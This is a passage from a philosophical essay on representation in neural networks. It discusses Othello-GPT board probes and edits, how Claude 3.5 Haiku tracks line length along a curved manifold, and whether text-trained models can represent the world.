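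Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point about comparisons between networks. In 2024, other researchers proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that large models grow more alike because they all approach the structure of one underlying reality. The evidence is that different models increasingly treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren object that such agreement doesn't settle what any state represents, or whether it helps the model to do anything. They also cite a 2026 study which found that bigger models offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. Correcting for this removed many of the earlier effects, though some more local similarities remained.

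### Training in place of evolution

The blind agent did not evolve, so on a strictly evolutionary version of teleosemantics its memory has no content. On Shea's broader version, an outcome can also be a function because learning from feedback reinforced it or because the system was deliberately designed to produce it. A rat's function of getting to T comes partly from learning, because food reinforced its earlier trips there.

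Reaching the goal seems to be a function of the blind agent for the same reason. Reward strengthened whatever changes to the network led it to goals. The trained agent also meets Shea's requirement of robustness, because it reaches goals from many starting points in buildings it has never visited. The reward also helps to explain why the memory should be about walls and openings. Walls determined how long each path was, so a network that kept track of them earned more. (Language models learn first from predicting the next word and often later from human feedback, and it is less obvious which outcomes outside the text that reinforces.)

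A thought experiment by Donald Davidson raises a problem for any view that relies on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" behaves just like the original, but its inner states have not gained a function from its past. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it once Swampman had learned from feedback.

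A network could be in the same position. The untrained agents in the transplant study had random settings, and by an absurd stroke of luck one of them might have had exactly the settings that 2 billion steps of training produced in another. It would reach 95 per cent of its goals, and every experiment on its memory would give the same results. Yet on Shea's view its memory would represent nothing, at least until feedback changed the network or somebody chose to keep it because it worked. (Ordinary copies of a trained network are different, because engineers make them on account of what the original learned to do.)

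Anyone who finds this unacceptable can say that what matters is how the system works now, but then they need some other account of what counts as success. Without one, it is hard to say why a lucky network that walks into a wall has made a mistake rather than succeeded in finding the wall.

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) doubts that training alone is enough. Wu distinguishes a statistical encoding, which captures regularities in data, from a state that the system uses because of what it is about and whose errors count as failures for the system itself. Learning clearly produces statistical encodings. Wu argues that the main theories, including teleosemantics, don't explain how a system first comes to have the second kind of state, because at some point they assume that the system already uses its states as representations. Wu offers no alternative theory.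 For the blind agent, though, moving the remembered doorway and closing the real one would test most of what this distinction requires.

If the memory represents something, the content "there is a way through over there" is enough to explain the shortcuts. "Over there" has to include a direction and a rough distance from the starting point, because the second agent could not find the opening without them. The content need not include the shape of the room or the second wall of the corridor, even when the decoder draws them. It is about the simulated house in which the agent is moving, so bricking up the doorway in the real house it was modeled on would not make the agent wrong.

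## A network trained on Othello moves and its record of the board

In the late 1980s Paul Churchland applied structural representation to artificial networks, proposing that a network's states get their content from their positions in an activation space. Each unit in a layer supplies one coordinate, so any pattern of activity across the layer is a point in that space. Suppose a layer of two units responds to three faces with (0.9, 0.2), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9). The first two points are 0.14 apart and the third is about 1 away from both, so the layer responds similarly to the first two faces and differently to the third.

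Layers with different numbers of units have different activation spaces, which makes it hard to say that two such networks have the same content. In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell avoided this problem by measuring the distance between every two activation patterns within each network, then correlating those distances across networks. The distances were strongly correlated for networks that had learned to classify colours, even when the networks had different numbers of units. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie argued that a trained network succeeds because relations among its activation patterns mirror relations in the domain of its task. But Townsend found that the relations among patterns can differ between face-recognition networks trained on the same task, which makes it less likely that the task requires any particular arrangement.

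These comparisons don't show whether a network uses the distances. The best-known experiments that test this, by changing a network's inner states, involve the board game Othello.

### Nothing but lists of moves

Othello has a board of 64 squares with four discs in the middle at the start. Black and white take turns to add a disc. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. If C3 is empty, C4 holds an opponent's disc and C5 holds one of the player's own, then C3 is a legal move. (Letters give the row and numbers the column.)

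Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. It is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with eight layers and 512 numbers per layer for each move. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. C4 is word 20 and C5 is word 21, but nothing in the network's design makes these two words neighbours. The training data were 20 million games of legal moves picked at random by a program, and did not include the rules or any depiction of the board.

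After training, the network's first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent. They also trained a network on about 140,000 championship games, and its first choice was illegal 5 per cent of the time.

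### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the 512 numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. A nonlinear probe has a small layer of its own in between. These were the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
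| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which scientists talk about representation, which are useful for sorting such results. At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use the state.

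The first level is too easy to reach here. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the list of moves, together with the rules, determines a unique board. The input therefore already carries all the information about the board, and so would any state that preserved the input. The probes are more informative about the second level. Researchers often treat information as usable if a linear probe can read it, since the next stage of a network could do much the same. The result didn't clearly meet that standard, because only the nonlinear probe worked well, and such a probe might do some of the reconstruction of the board itself. It can't have done all of it, though, since the same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network.

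### Changing a disc

To reach the third level, Li and colleagues edited the network's activity. They gave the network part of a game, paused it partway through its layers, and adjusted the 512 numbers in small steps until the probe read one chosen square differently, for example as black instead of white. When the network continued, the next layer tended to restore the original disc, so they repeated the edit at each later layer.

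If the network uses its record of the board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. The researchers took as many of its top predictions as there were legal moves on that board, and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, they chose boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned what to predict for these boards by remembering similar games, because no legal game reaches them.

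Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe can read this with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy. A linear probe trained to classify discs as black or white never does better than about 75 per cent.

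Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign, which makes *m* × *t* positive. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of *m* and *t*, and no weighted sum gives the right colour in all four cases. The network encodes *m*, which a linear probe can read, but the researchers had been looking for colour.

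This also made editing easier. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activity in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02. They also found a linear code for which discs had just been flipped. But the network can't be updating its board one move at a time, as the ant updates its home vector, because that would take about 60 layers, one for each move in a full game, and the network has only eight.

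So the board is in a usable format, and the network uses it. The format alone would be little evidence of what a network does with its information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even in a version of Othello-GPT with only one layer.

### Two openings, one board

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven larger or differently designed models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. With enough random games, all of them almost always chose a legal move. The researchers then mapped one model's activity onto another's and found that the models' states were 69 to 97 per cent similar after the mapping. In the examples they illustrate, the square whose code was closest to that of the model's top choice was next to that choice on the board. Yuan and Søgaard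 consider their results much stronger evidence for an inner board than the earlier work.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence in one important respect because, as Landau and Keren pointed out, it doesn't show what either model uses. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, such models still chose an illegal move more than a quarter of the time, yet their states were 73 to 97 per cent similar. Models can evidently agree this closely without keeping an accurate record of the board, perhaps because they all encode the same lists of moves. Baker and colleagues describe a stricter comparison, in which researchers feed one network's activity into the later layers of another and see whether the second still performs its task. This resembles the memory transplant between blind agents and would test what the networks use.

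Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, questioned whether choosing legal moves is good evidence that a network keeps a record of the board. They imagined a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the game, but it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

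Their own two tests use longer continuations. The first checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board, as it should if it has recovered the rules. The second checks whether, when two openings lead to different boards, the network finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 on the first test and found essentially all of the distinguishing continuations on the second. The championship network scored 0.00 on the first and found 27 per cent of the continuations on the second.

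The scoring method may explain part of this failure. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave each of its moves a probability of at least 1 per cent. Good players avoid terrible moves, so a network that imitates them should give many legal moves a very low probability, and small differences around the threshold would count against it. The result of another test is harder to explain this way. When the researchers replaced one in ten of each network's moves with another legal move chosen at random, the network trained on random games still completed 97 per cent of its games without an illegal move, compared with 5 per cent for the championship network.

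That difference matters on the account in *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025), which proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. Yetman thinks that someone who always holds a map upside down, and so gets robustly lost, still has a map. A probe can read much of the board from both Othello networks, but only the one trained on random games handles unexpected moves.

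### A board or a bag of rules

In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that even this network had learned "a bag of heuristics". According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Lin's group found units in the middle layers that respond to specific patterns of discs, each of which makes a particular move legal. They intervened on these units and confirmed that the units were responsible for predicting those moves. The 2025 study searches for such units automatically by checking whether a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board can predict when a unit is active. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Lin's group also found a unit that responds to a trapping move and updates the record of the trapped discs.

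A bag of local rules still needs an inner board, because the rules apply to the contents of squares. The rule "C3 is legal if it is empty, C4 is yours and C5 is mine", for example, takes the contents of three squares as its input. Counting every playable square, direction and possible length of the trapped line gives 960 such patterns, and a move is legal exactly when at least one of the patterns for its square is present. A network with a unit for each pattern would never make a mistake about which moves are legal if its record of the squares was right, but it would lack a single general rule for trapping discs that it could apply anywhere on the board.

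The edits show that the network uses its codes for individual squares, and that it uses them in combination, because turning C5 into "mine" makes C3 legal only if C4 is "yours". This arguably satisfies DEF3. A unit that responds only when C4 and C5 belong to different players is sensitive to a relation between two codes, and that relation seems to correspond to one between two discs. But the relation covers only who owns the discs and leaves out the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 lies between C3 and C5. In a network with 960 patterns, the layout would be built into which squares each unit takes input from, and no relation among the codes would have to correspond to it.

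The geometry of the probes is a candidate for such a relation. When Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes and joined the points for neighbouring squares, the result looked something like a grid, though even the untrained network produced a jumbled version. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found more order. They describe the network's record using one vector for each square, one for each colour, and a matrix that binds the two together. The codes for "C4 is mine" and "F6 is mine" therefore share a colour vector, while those for "C4 is mine" and "C4 is yours" share a square vector. The linear probes can be rebuilt from these components, whose geometry reflects the layout of the board.

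But distances in activation space can change without affecting anything a network does. Suppose that the next layer reads a pattern of activity *x* by taking weighted sums *w* · *x*. Now stretch the space with any invertible matrix *M*, so that *x* becomes *Mx*, and replace each set of weights *w* with (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*. Then

(*M*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* · *Mx* = *w* · *x*,

so every reading is the same as before, even if squares whose codes were close together are now far apart. This is like rearranging the cells of the visual cortex with all their connections intact, and it is also a problem for anyone who wants to base content on the distances that Laakso and Cottrell measured.

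The layout of the codes matters only if some part of the network computes with it. For example, the same step in activation space might lead from any square's code to the code for the square on its right, and the network might use this step to follow a row of discs anywhere on the board. To test this, an experimenter could look for a small change to the later layers that makes the network skip every other square when it follows a row in the top half of the board, so that it treats C5 as next to C3. If the network uses a shared step, the same change should also make it skip squares in the bottom half, where it would start to predict moves that are legal only in this altered version of Othello. If it has a separate pattern for each line, its predictions for the bottom half should not change.

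Damage alone would be unlikely to make the network produce the right moves for a different game. The experimenter could also test the altered network on games played by the altered rule. If it did well there and badly at ordinary Othello, its success would depend on the match between its inner layout and the board's, much as the ants on stilts got home when they had also walked out on stilts.

### What the record is about

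In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a state in a language model represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. Probes provide evidence about the first criterion and edits about the second. The third is harder to apply to Othello-GPT, because whether a state is mistaken depends on what it represents. It might represent the board, or only which moves may come next, which is all the network was trained to predict.

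Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, provide evidence for the second answer. They retrained Othello networks on small sets of examples in which each board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and then tested how the networks labelled new games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. The Othello-trained transformer did so about 70 per cent of the time, about as often as a transformer that had not been trained on Othello. The trained networks were also more likely to give different boards the same label if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers retrained networks to output the board itself, the predicted board often had the same legal moves as the real one, even when some of its discs were wrong. They conclude that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to work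 out the next move.

Nanda and colleagues had already noticed something similar. From about move 30, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the network may have a shortcut for predicting them. But it still uses its record of the board, since edits to that record late in the game changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors.

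The retraining results show what a network uses when it learns a new task, which may differ from what it uses in the task it already knows. Boards with the same legal moves may also be alike in other ways. The linear probe's 99.6 per cent accuracy covers all the squares, including many whose discs don't affect the next move, and a record of legal next moves alone wouldn't include those discs.

How far ahead "what may come next" extends also matters, because two boards can allow the same next moves but different moves three turns later. By a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s, the smallest description of a game like this treats two positions as different exactly when some sequence of future moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. A complete record of the legal futures would therefore have to reflect every difference between boards that could affect which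 moves are legal, now or later. It could ignore which player is black, as the "mine" and "yours" code does, because the same futures remain legal if we swap the colours of all the discs and also swap whose turn it is.

The minimal content of the code for a square is therefore that the square is empty, holds a disc belonging to the player about to move, or holds one of the opponent's. Colour isn't part of it. "C3 is a legal move" would be too weak, because it wouldn't explain why changing the code for one square adds some moves and removes others, just as the rules require, even on boards that no game could reach. The position of the square in a grid isn't yet part of the content either. The words for squares are arbitrary labels, and it is our convention that word 20 stands for the fourth square in the third row. A game with the same rules played on 64 numbered cards would produce the same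 lists. (Whether a model that has only ever received symbols can represent anything beyond them is a larger question, and language models are a better test of it.)

On this view, the network misrepresents the board if its code marks C5 as "mine" when the moves so far have made it the opponent's. An experimenter can cause such an error by editing this code, and the network then predicts a move that would be legal if the code were right, which meets Harding's third criterion. If the code were only about the next move, mislabeling a disc that doesn't affect that move wouldn't count as an error.

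The network also makes mistakes without any interference. Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent by move 58. The board probes also become less accurate towards the end. Researchers could check whether the illegal moves that the network rates most highly would be legal on the board that the probe reads from its activity at that moment. If they usually would be, the network has misrepresented the board and then applied the rules correctly to it. If the board is usually right, the error occurs later, when the network uses that record to predict moves.

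## A language model that tracks the length of a line of text

The codes for squares in Othello-GPT have a geometry that reflects the layout of the board, but nobody has shown that the network computes with that layout. There is better evidence that a commercial language model computes with the geometry of its codes, in this case codes for the length of a line of text. Emails, court judgments and scanned articles often have lines of limited width, and a model trained to predict such text has to predict where each line ends. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The number for "aluminum" does not indicate that the word has eight letters.

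In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose so that no line exceeded a chosen limit, which ranged from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the new breaks with high probability at every limit.

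### One line in numbers

One of their texts has a limit of 50 characters per line. Its unfinished last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", takes 10 characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only 8 are left, so the line should break. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits on the line.

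To get this right, the model needs the length of the line so far (42), the limit (50), the difference between them (8) and the length of a word it hasn't yet produced (10). It also has to infer the limit. An earlier line of 49 characters shows that the limit is at least 49. The next word, "the", would have brought that line to 53, so the limit must be below 53.

### How the model counts

Most of the counting happens in attention heads. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and brings in information from those with the most weight. Gurnee and colleagues found five important heads in the model's first layer. Each puts its weight on the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads it over recent tokens. The weight on the line break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens ago the line began. The head's output corresponds to about four characters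 for each of those tokens, with a correction if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. The heads make this shift at different points in the line, so together they cover all of it. Heads in the second layer refine the result.

Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie in order along an irregular corkscrew-shaped curve in activation space, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation among them.

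Gurnee and colleagues also used a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a stock of 10 million. Ten features track the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. The researchers compare these features to place cells, treating the line of text as a one-dimensional track.

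A curve is a good compromise for storing a count. If the 150 counts lay on a straight line, either the gaps between them would be tiny and easily lost in noise, or the activity for high counts would be enormous. If each count had its own dimension, the model would need 150 dimensions, and 41 would be no more similar to 42 than to 141. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a curve would arise without design by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a similar rippled curve. Since packing an ordered quantity into a few dimensions seems to be enough to produce such a curve, the shape alone is weak evidence that a network uses it.

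### Comparing the count with the width

At each line break, the model also records the line's width along a similar curve. Several attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. An attention head decides how much weight to give an earlier token by transforming the activity at that token and the current one, then measuring how well the results line up. The boundary heads' transformation twists the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

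In a simplified version, both curves are circles with 150 steps, so each character is a turn of 2.4 degrees. Let *i* be the count and *k* the width, and suppose a head turns every count forward by 8 characters. The score is then cos(2.4° × (*i* + 8 − *k*)).

| Characters so far | Line width | Characters left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
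| 42 | 100 | 58 | −0.50 |

The score depends only on how many characters are left, so the same head works for every line width. A single circle gives a very broad peak, and the extra dimensions of the real curve sharpen it.

One head still isn't enough to estimate the characters left well. In the simplified version, a head whose score peaks at 11 characters left has the same score at 5 and at 17, because both are 6 away from the peak. Gurnee and colleagues report that one of the real heads can't distinguish 5 from 17 either. Other boundary heads peak at other distances, and the heads' combined output gives a good estimate.

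Near its final layers, the model combines this estimate with the length of the most likely next word. The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, it ranked a place that needed a line break above one that didn't 91 per cent of the time. They think some further process must be involved, especially for words made of several tokens.

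### Making the model miscount

Erasing the dimensions that carry the count made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. In a more precise experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activity for 42 characters in the "aluminum" text with the average for other counts. With a limit of 50 characters, the word and its full stop fit only if the line so far has 40 or fewer. Changing only the six dimensions of the count curve changed whether the model predicted a break, and so did changing the estimate of characters left.

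Gurnee and colleagues could also mislead the model by changing the text instead of intervening on the model's activity. Some of the heads involved in counting usually attend to the previous line break. In files that record changes to computer code, they attend instead to the characters @@, which mark a place from which it can make sense to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the "aluminum" text without changing the length of the lines, these heads gave it some of their attention, which disrupted the prediction of a line break.

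They then tried 180 other pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the top prediction. The few with a large effect mostly came from code. Pairs that received more of the heads' weight tended to change the prediction more.

A mistake caused by @@ looks more like a misrepresentation, in which the model represents a definite but wrong line length, than a malfunction. The heads respond to @@ as training shaped them to, and that response is useful in code. The case resembles the cricket that flees from a loudspeaker. Erasing the count is more like damage, because it leaves the model with no count rather than a wrong one.

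The best evidence that the model represents a specific wrong length comes from a version in which it had to choose the shorter of two lines. Inserting @@ in one line could make the model choose that line wrongly, but it chose correctly when the text after the @@ was longer than the whole other line. We would expect this if the model measured the line containing the @@ from that point onwards. For the "aluminum" text, an experimenter could insert the @@ and then use a probe to read the count and the width. If the probe gave a specific wrong length, and the model broke lines where that length would have been right, the model would be misrepresenting the line. If the readings did not indicate a specific length, "malfunction" or "interference" would be a better word.

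Lines of wrapped prose end at a certain distance from where they began, and training on such text favoured states that matched that distance. The distance from an @@ doesn't explain why the model succeeds on prose. This counts against the view that the state represents the number of characters since the last marker of any kind. On that view, counting from @@ would be accurate, just as a frog's response to a pellet would be accurate if its prey detector represented "fly or pellet".

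The model can misplace a line break even when it measures the line correctly. For example, it may fail to predict a break because it expects "tin" when the next word is "aluminum".

### Neuron, feature or curve

We can't tell whether the model uses relations among its vehicles until we know what those vehicles are. The vehicles that carry the count could be single neurons, the ten features or positions along the curve.

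Many researchers turned from neurons to features because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with learned features.

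In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a model's neurons fire and what those neurons contribute to its output. One neuron fires for two unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

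Even a network with tidy neurons may need many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons had to stay active at each token in 23 open models to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

This debate doesn't settle what carries the character count, because it concerns neurons in the layers that alternate with the attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues found that the attention heads affect the count four times as much as those layers do. Even if every neuron in the model had a single clear function, the vehicle of the count might not be a neuron.

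The features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. The ten features mark points along the curve, and a blend of two or three neighbouring features closely approximates the points in between. However, the boundary heads use a weighted sum of the whole pattern of activity rather than individual features, and changing that pattern within six dimensions was enough to change the line breaks. The best candidate for the vehicle is therefore a position in that six-dimensional space, and the features are a convenient way for researchers to describe it.

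### From DEF1 to DEF4

The count easily meets DEF1, as most detectors do. Each state occurs at roughly the right point in the line, and the substitutions show that the model uses these states.

DEF2 requires the model to use relations among the vehicles. A list that gives each count its own effect could not explain what the model does, because a count of 42 requires a break before "aluminum" when the line width is 50 but not when it is 100. A longer list, with an entry for every pair of count and line width, could explain it. That list would have 22,500 entries for counts and widths from 1 to 150.

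The twist is evidence against such a list. Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely the directions for counts and widths align, with 1 being perfect alignment. Before a boundary head's transformation, the best alignment was only about 0.25, where count and width were equal. After the transformation, it was about 1, where the count was slightly below the width. An ordinary head chosen at random from the same layer produced almost no such pattern. One set of weights therefore handles all the widths by moving every count the same way along the curve. Researchers have yet to test for this kind of shared step in Othello-GPT.

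This is possible because the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to one built from regular waves. Gurnee and colleagues show mathematically that a single linear transformation can slide a curve built this way along itself, which is not true of most rippled curves.

The twist also avoids the problem of stretched activation spaces. If the space were stretched and the weights adjusted to match, the heads would still move each count along by the same number of characters. So the model seems to use the order and spacing of counts along the curve, not their distances in activation space. The order of the counts also meets Shea's requirement that the relation exist independently of how later processing reacts to it, since the counts are already in order on the curve before a boundary head reads them.

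DEF3 also requires some component to be sensitive to the relation, and the boundary heads meet this requirement. Their scores depend on both the count and the width, just as the fly's steering depends on both its heading and its goal. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in real text, the weight each head gave to the line break peaked at a different distance from the end of the line.

DEF4 requires different mathematical operations. The model adds up lengths, subtracts the count from the line width, and compares the result with the length of a word. These operations probably satisfy DEF4, although the addition is partly a rule of thumb and the comparison isn't fully understood.

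The case is weakest on DEF2's requirement that the correspondence help explain success. Artiga wrote that someone still had to show that neural networks pass his test of weakening the match between relations. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku show that the model uses the quantities, because they changed one quantity at a time in a single line. The evidence that it uses the relation comes mainly from the heads' weights. An experimenter could look for a small change to the boundary heads that makes lines of up to 80 characters break five characters early. If the same change also made lines of up to 120 characters break five characters early, the heads would be using one relation for all widths.

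In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried strengthening the match instead. They added a small set of trainable weights to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose predicted line breaks missed the correct place by 13.5 characters on average. They trained these weights only to move the model's activity at each count closer to an ideal, evenly spaced helix, not to predict line breaks. The average miss fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

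This is impressive, but moving each count to its ideal place improves the relations among the counts and may also make each count easier to tell from the others. The training may have had other effects as well. In a parallel task, Todd and colleagues trained the same model in the same way to answer questions such as which month comes four months after June, and its accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent. When they copied only the improved geometry into the original model, accuracy reached 37.3 per cent. Most of the gain therefore depended on changes outside the geometry they had targeted, and the same could be true of line breaks.

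### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The curve was much less clear in GPT-2, an older model that also predicted only 12 to 20 per cent of line breaks correctly. The largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7 per cent correctly and the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, so size doesn't explain the difference. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. In all of these models the count was easiest to read in a later layer than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

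A model can predict line breaks poorly even when a linear probe can read the count from it. The probe read the count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet Pythia-160m predicted only 36.1 per cent of breaks correctly. Perhaps it has the count but uses it poorly. T-Tech didn't intervene on any model to find out, and it wrapped every text at 150 characters, so the study can't show whether these models compare the count with different line widths.

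In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for such curves in four other tasks, including tracking bracket depth and position in a table. They found the curves where a model could work out the quantity directly from the tokens, but not where it had to combine information from different positions or infer the quantity from meaning. Character count is something of an exception, since a model has to add up lengths from across the line. They also found that how much the curves twist differs greatly between models, so the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not be typical.

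### Compared with the jellyfish

The case for constancy is stronger for the model than for the box jellyfish. Ten short tokens might take up 20 characters and ten long ones 80, so the number of tokens is an ambiguous guide to length. The counting heads start from roughly the number of tokens and correct it using the tokens' lengths. This fits Schulte's account of constancy, and in the model researchers have traced the mechanism instead of inferring it from behaviour. A direct test would compare lines with the same number of characters but very different numbers of tokens. If the model's count were the same for these lines, it would be tracking length.

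The kind of ambiguity that concerned Burge is missing here. A given string of tokens has only one length, so the model has to go beyond its input only to find the limit. The 49-character line in the "aluminum" text is consistent with a limit of 49, 50, 51 or 52, and at 52 the word and its full stop would just have fitted. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the evidence from several lines.

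The trained jellyfish is a better example of decoupling than the language model, because its response to faint stripes depends on earlier collisions that are no longer part of its input. The model's state at the word "called" is different after 42 characters than after 12, so it doesn't depend only on the current token. But the earlier tokens remain available to the attention heads, and the model recomputes the count at each token, whereas the ant keeps a running total. Nobody has shown that a language model uses its character count offline, for instance to plan the layout of lines before writing them.

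### What the count is about

The minimal content of the count is "about this many characters so far on this line". The content has to include an amount, because "the line is nearly full" wouldn't explain why the same count leads to a line break at one line width but not at another. It has to be approximate, because probes that read the count from the early layers are typically off by about 5 characters. It also has to be about length rather than the number of tokens, because that number doesn't determine whether a word will fit.

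As with the ant's home vector, the unit doesn't matter, as long as it is the same for the line so far, the line width and the next word. The content doesn't have to include anything visual either, because a line can have 42 characters without being displayed, although Gurnee and colleagues describe the model as perceiving visual properties of text. Printed width is different from character count, since an "m" takes up more room than an "i" in most printed books. If a model learned to predict line breaks in text wrapped by printed width, and its count grew faster for wide letters, there would be a reason to include something about the page in the content.

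It is easier to accept that a language model represents the length of a line than that it represents a town or a colour. Line length is a property of the text, which the model receives as input and was trained to predict, and a wrong length leads directly to a wrong prediction. Anyone who claims that the model represents a town would also have to explain how an internal state formed from words comes to be about the place and not only the words people use for it.

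The model never receives characters, so a sceptic could still say that its count is only about tokens, and that the model is just adding up numbers that training has attached to them. But the total is useful only because each number matches the number of characters in the written token. Suppose an experimenter gave every token a new spelling, kept its number the same, and wrapped the text according to the new spellings. The model would count as before, so it would expect the lines to end in the wrong places.

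## Whether text-trained language models represent the world beyond text

A character count describes only the text, but people use words such as "coconut" and "Warsaw" to talk about a fruit and a city. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the words refer to.

In their story, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus finds the cable and listens in. It knows no English at first, but it is very good at spotting patterns and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts replying to one of the islanders, much as the other would have. The octopus may send a sensible answer to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and has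 no way to connect the signals with one.

Bender and Koller's story was about understanding language, but Williams applies it to inner states and asks whether anything inside a model trained only on text could represent coconuts. The story is most convincing if a state can be about coconuts only through some causal or informational contact with them. But a map in a drawer in Australia can still be about Europe, so some philosophers have looked to structure as another way for a state to be about something. Anders Søgaard argues that if relations among a model's states for words match relations among the things those words stand for, the match can give the states their meaning.

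### Colours, places and dates

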